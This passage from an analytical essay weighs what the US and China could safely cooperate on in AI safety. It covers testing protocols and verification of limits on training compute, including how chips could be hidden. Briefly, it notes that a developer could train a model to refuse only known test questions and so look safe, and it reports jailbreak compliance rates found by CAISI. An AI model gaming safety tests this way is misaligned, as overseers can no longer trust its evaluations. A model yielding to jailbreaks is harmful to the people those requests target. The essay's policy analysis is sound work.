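Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made an earlier, more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, 430 in all, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database.

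They then graded how far the two countries agreed. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material matched, "moderate" meant some agreement but important differences, and "weak" meant that the two countries mostly understood or emphasised the issue differently.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
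| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by attacking them; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

The strongest agreement is on the least controversial subjects, such as making software reliable and consulting people, which leave diplomats little to negotiate. The subjects with moderate agreement are more interesting, especially dangerous capabilities. At the time, CAICT tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. The Americans asked how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what that person could already find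 on the internet. A model that recited an encyclopedia entry on nerve gas might fail the Chinese test but pass the American one. CAICT's new benchmark has probably narrowed this difference.

Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, so some of the American half of the table is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch. Interest in testing for weapons and cyberattacks has survived the change of president better than interest in bias. Two of the researchers graded each case of agreement independently and settled their differences by discussion, but the team did not measure how consistently its members had labelled the passages.

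They recommend different forums for different subjects:

- **Governments** would discuss tests for abilities that matter to national security, and how to keep models away from criminals and terrorists.
- **Standards bodies** would deal with reliability and resistance to attack as ordinary product safety.
- **Companies** would work on labels showing where a picture or video came from, perhaps by admitting Chinese firms to C2PA, an industry group that already does this.
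- **Unofficial experts** would compare ways of registering models and setting limits on computing power.

Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices fits the first suggestion. But the researchers warn that agreement on a topic does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

### What could go wrong when rivals share research

Two governments can fear the same AI risk and still have good reasons not to work on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) names four dangers. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries use.

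The first danger arises because safety research often makes models more useful. For instance, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it both better behaved and a better product. The third danger also involves secrets outside AI, because researchers need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage a model could do to it.

The researchers rated the four dangers in four areas of work.

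| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | An opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

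"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification methods and protocols are better areas for cooperation between rivals than infrastructure or evaluations, though it does not rule out the latter two. Sharing protocols is fairly safe because they record what both sides already know. Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can also be used to train AI for weapons.

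These ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits. This makes protocols look better than they should, since they are safe partly because they add little new knowledge. The rating for verification also covers research into methods, which is much less sensitive than letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre to use them.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked. American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field,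 although most of the Americans' papers have no foreign co-authors.

### A glossary, a protocol and a set of questions

A shared glossary passes all four tests. Defining "incident" or "loss of control" does not make a model more capable or require anyone to reveal a secret. The unofficial teams from Brookings and Tsinghua have already shown that experts can do this work. The main risk is political, since each side will prefer definitions that cover more of the other's accidents.

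Agreeing on a testing protocol is harder, because differences in method can change the result. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer, and it succeeds in 2% of attempts. If an American laboratory gives the model one attempt and a Chinese laboratory gives it 100, the first will probably see a failure, while the second has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. Each might accuse the other of bad faith. A protocol could fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the time limit and how testers report results. It could do this without giving either country a new ability.

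If laboratories share their techniques for getting the best performance out of a model so that a test is fair, they could also improve a rival's models. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks if told to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some products. The protocol could instead require testers to "make a serious effort" and leave the methods to them, but then nobody would know whether the two laboratories had tried equally hard. The risk of helping a rival hardly matters for tests of reliability, so the two countries could share everything there, but for tests of hacking they would have to accept results that they could only roughly compare.

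This may be a good time for the two countries to agree on how to test AI agents, because agreement will be easier before each has written its own rules. Chinese experts have proposed eight new standards for agents, including standards for security testing, with six of the eight as priorities for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

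Rivals cannot safely share a set of test questions about dangerous biology. Good questions focus on the steps where an untrained person would get stuck, so the list would show a weapons programme which steps American experts think are hard. Sharing the marking scheme would be worse, because it contains the answers. A developer who had the questions could also train a model to refuse only those, which would make the model look safe. Someone with worse intentions could use the score to measure progress towards a dangerous model.

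Each government could keep its test questions secret and share only their format, some harmless examples, and perhaps whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. To prove that it had not changed the questions after seeing the results, it could hand over a digital fingerprint of the file before testing. The fingerprint would not reveal the questions, but changing a single word would produce a different one. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with sealed computing environments that keep test data private. A developer would still have to trust whoever built the environment, so the environment itself would need to be verified.

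### A promise that someone could check

Amodei asked the UN Security Council in September for ways to verify promises about AI. The US and China could, for example, each promise to give the other 30 days' notice before allowing a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Biden's executive order used the same figure to decide which companies had to report to the US government. This promise would be milder than most proposals because it would not stop anyone from training a model, but a country could still break it.

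An H200 chip can do about a thousand trillion operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the 20,000 chips Moonshot reportedly has access to would need about 145 days to reach the limit. The other government has to notice that those chips are in use, or learn about them some other way.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it reveals | Readiness |
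|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions between a government's list and other evidence | Anything left off the list | Where large data centres are and who plans a big run | Possible now |
| Chip counts | Whether a country or site has enough chips for a big run | Smuggled or uncounted chips; what the chips are doing | Total computing power | Possible in part |
| Power use | A large data centre in operation | Small or mixed sites; whether the chips are training a model | Little from a satellite, much more from a meter | Possible now for large sites |
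| Inspections | Extra chips at a declared site; false records | Secret sites | Equipment, layout and security systems | Possible if both governments agree |
| Hardware checks | How much work the chips did, and perhaps what kind | Chips without the feature; successful tampering | Little if the design is sound, a great deal if it has a backdoor | Early research |

**Declarations** are easy to make, but a government can declare only what it knows. China already makes companies file details of some algorithms and security assessments with the internet regulator, but this requirement covers services that could influence public opinion, not training runs. Chinese officials describe a system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators re-examine a sample. The United States lost its reporting rule along with Biden's order, so Washington would have to make companies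 report their plans before it could keep this promise.

**Chip counts** with small errors could miss enough chips for the forbidden run. A government with a year to spare could complete that run on about 8,000 hidden H200s. If the government owned a million such chips, a counting error of less than 1% would be enough to hide them. The H200s held up in Hong Kong would be enough for about 75 such runs. Factories and sellers have records of most advanced chips, but the records get worse as people resell the chips, and they contain little information about Huawei's chips, which never leave China.

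China also has a strong reason not to help with a chip count. An accurate count would show the United States which restricted chips had reached China and how, and Washington would use that information to tighten export controls. For a count to work, the United States would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for chips already in China, which Congress would hate.

**Power use** is harder to hide. With servers and cooling, 20,000 H200s need roughly 30 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellite pictures show cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI already uses them to estimate the size of large data centres. But 30 megawatts is a small share of the power used at the largest sites, and a company could split the run among several smaller ones, though it would be somewhat slower. The pictures also don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers'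 questions.

Inspections could help rivals check each other's promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors' access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. The paper also treats limits on computing as a stand-in for what governments would really want, such as an agreed demonstration that a model is safe, because researchers do not yet know how to provide one.

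An inspector could check the number of chips against the declaration and look at records of what the chips had been doing. A visit every three months would catch a 145-day training run in progress, but a yearly visit might miss it. If the developer saved copies of the model throughout training, inspectors could also repeat a few randomly chosen stages and see whether they got the same results. If 5% of 1,000 stages were falsely reported, repeating 50 stages chosen at random would catch at least one false report about 92% of the time. The inspectors would need the developer's data and model, so they would have to repeat the stages inside the developer's building, on machines that both sides trusted.

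Inspectors would also see things unrelated to the promise. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors could learn about the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. An American company that fears theft of its models has good reason to refuse inspections, and Chinese inspectors would learn what a company such as OpenAI has that DeepSeek lacks.

**Hardware checks** could reduce this problem. A chip, or a separate device attached to it, would record how much work it had done and sign the record so that nobody could forge it. The inspector would learn the total but nothing about the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some that depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are meant to overlap, so that a cheat who defeats one still faces the others.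 Much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attack. Bucknall and colleagues likewise call the methods for checking computing "nascent" and suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

Trust is a problem even if the engineering works. Most of the chips would come from an American company, and TC260 already lists backdoors in chips as a safety risk. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20. If Congress requires location or security features in exported chips, Beijing will find it harder to believe that a similar feature is meant to verify a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues propose that both sides develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws. Using a device separate from the chip would also help, because Chinese engineers could build half of the devices and the Americans could take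 apart any of that half.

### Could a country keep the promise and still be dangerous?

Even perfect verification would show only whether a promise had been kept, and a limit on training is a crude measure of danger. As methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a safe limit in one year may be too high two years later. A company can also avoid a large training run by distilling someone else's model. A rule that counts only the first stage of training would miss the further training that developers often use to improve a finished model. Notice of a training run would not have warned anyone of the Hugging Face break-in, because the danger came from agents that were already running.

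The other government would still learn from a notice when to pay attention. It might ask what tests the developer planned, or have its cyber defenders ready before the release. But the notice would also reveal how close the race was, which can make a nervous competitor hurry, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. That is a reason for the notice to include the size of the run but not its purpose or results.

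Some Americans would object that cooperation is unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* concedes that the United States might not need it if strong export controls and very good protection of its models kept it ahead. It could then regulate its own companies without worrying about anyone else, at least for a while. That looks optimistic when Chinese models are only some months behind, and a US lead would do nothing about accidents in China.

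Washington can test Chinese models that are free to download without any agreement. In 2025 CAISI found that the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. China cannot examine the leading American models in the same way because their developers keep them private. TC260 complains in its framework that closed models are hard for outsiders to audit. The Americans would therefore learn less from exchanging model tests than the Chinese would, and might want something else in return, such as access to records of how Chinese companies train their models.

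### What the nuclear test limit took

The closest arms-control precedent also involved a numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Each side could detect the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away with seismometers, but they could not agree on how large the explosions were.

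The rock under the main Soviet test site carried vibrations better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could look bigger from abroad than an American one of the same force. Some American officials accused Moscow of breaking the treaty's limit, but many seismologists thought the readings were consistent with it. The treaty did not come into force until 1990.

A limit on computing could cause the same dispute. If 20,000 H200 chips run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they will do about 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, well under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. An observer who assumed 60% would calculate a total just over the limit and wrongly accuse the country of breaking its promise. The chips can also do less precise calculations about twice as fast, so the two sides would have to agree on what counts as one operation.

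The United States and the Soviet Union made progress on verification by measuring nuclear explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an explosion at the American test site in Nevada, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. They put a cable in a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave them a better estimate of the explosion's size than distant instruments could, and they could use that estimate to check those instruments. Two years later, the two governments had agreed on a set of verification rules.

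The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. A training run is harder to detect than a large nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because from outside it looks like any other use of a data centre. Private companies also own most of the chips, whereas nuclear tests took place at a few government sites. And the treaty took 16 years to come into force after it was signed, which is longer than large language models have existed.

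The experiment would be easier to copy than the treaty. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing verification methods on a shared research cluster, which could be small. American and Chinese engineers could put a few hundred chips in a building in Geneva, few enough to stay under the computing limit in the November export rule. One team would run a job and keep its size secret, while the other tried to estimate the size from the power meter, the attached devices and a short inspection. Then they would swap roles. Neither side would have to open a real data centre or bring a model worth stealing, and both would learn how inaccurate their estimates were before anyone based an accusation on them.
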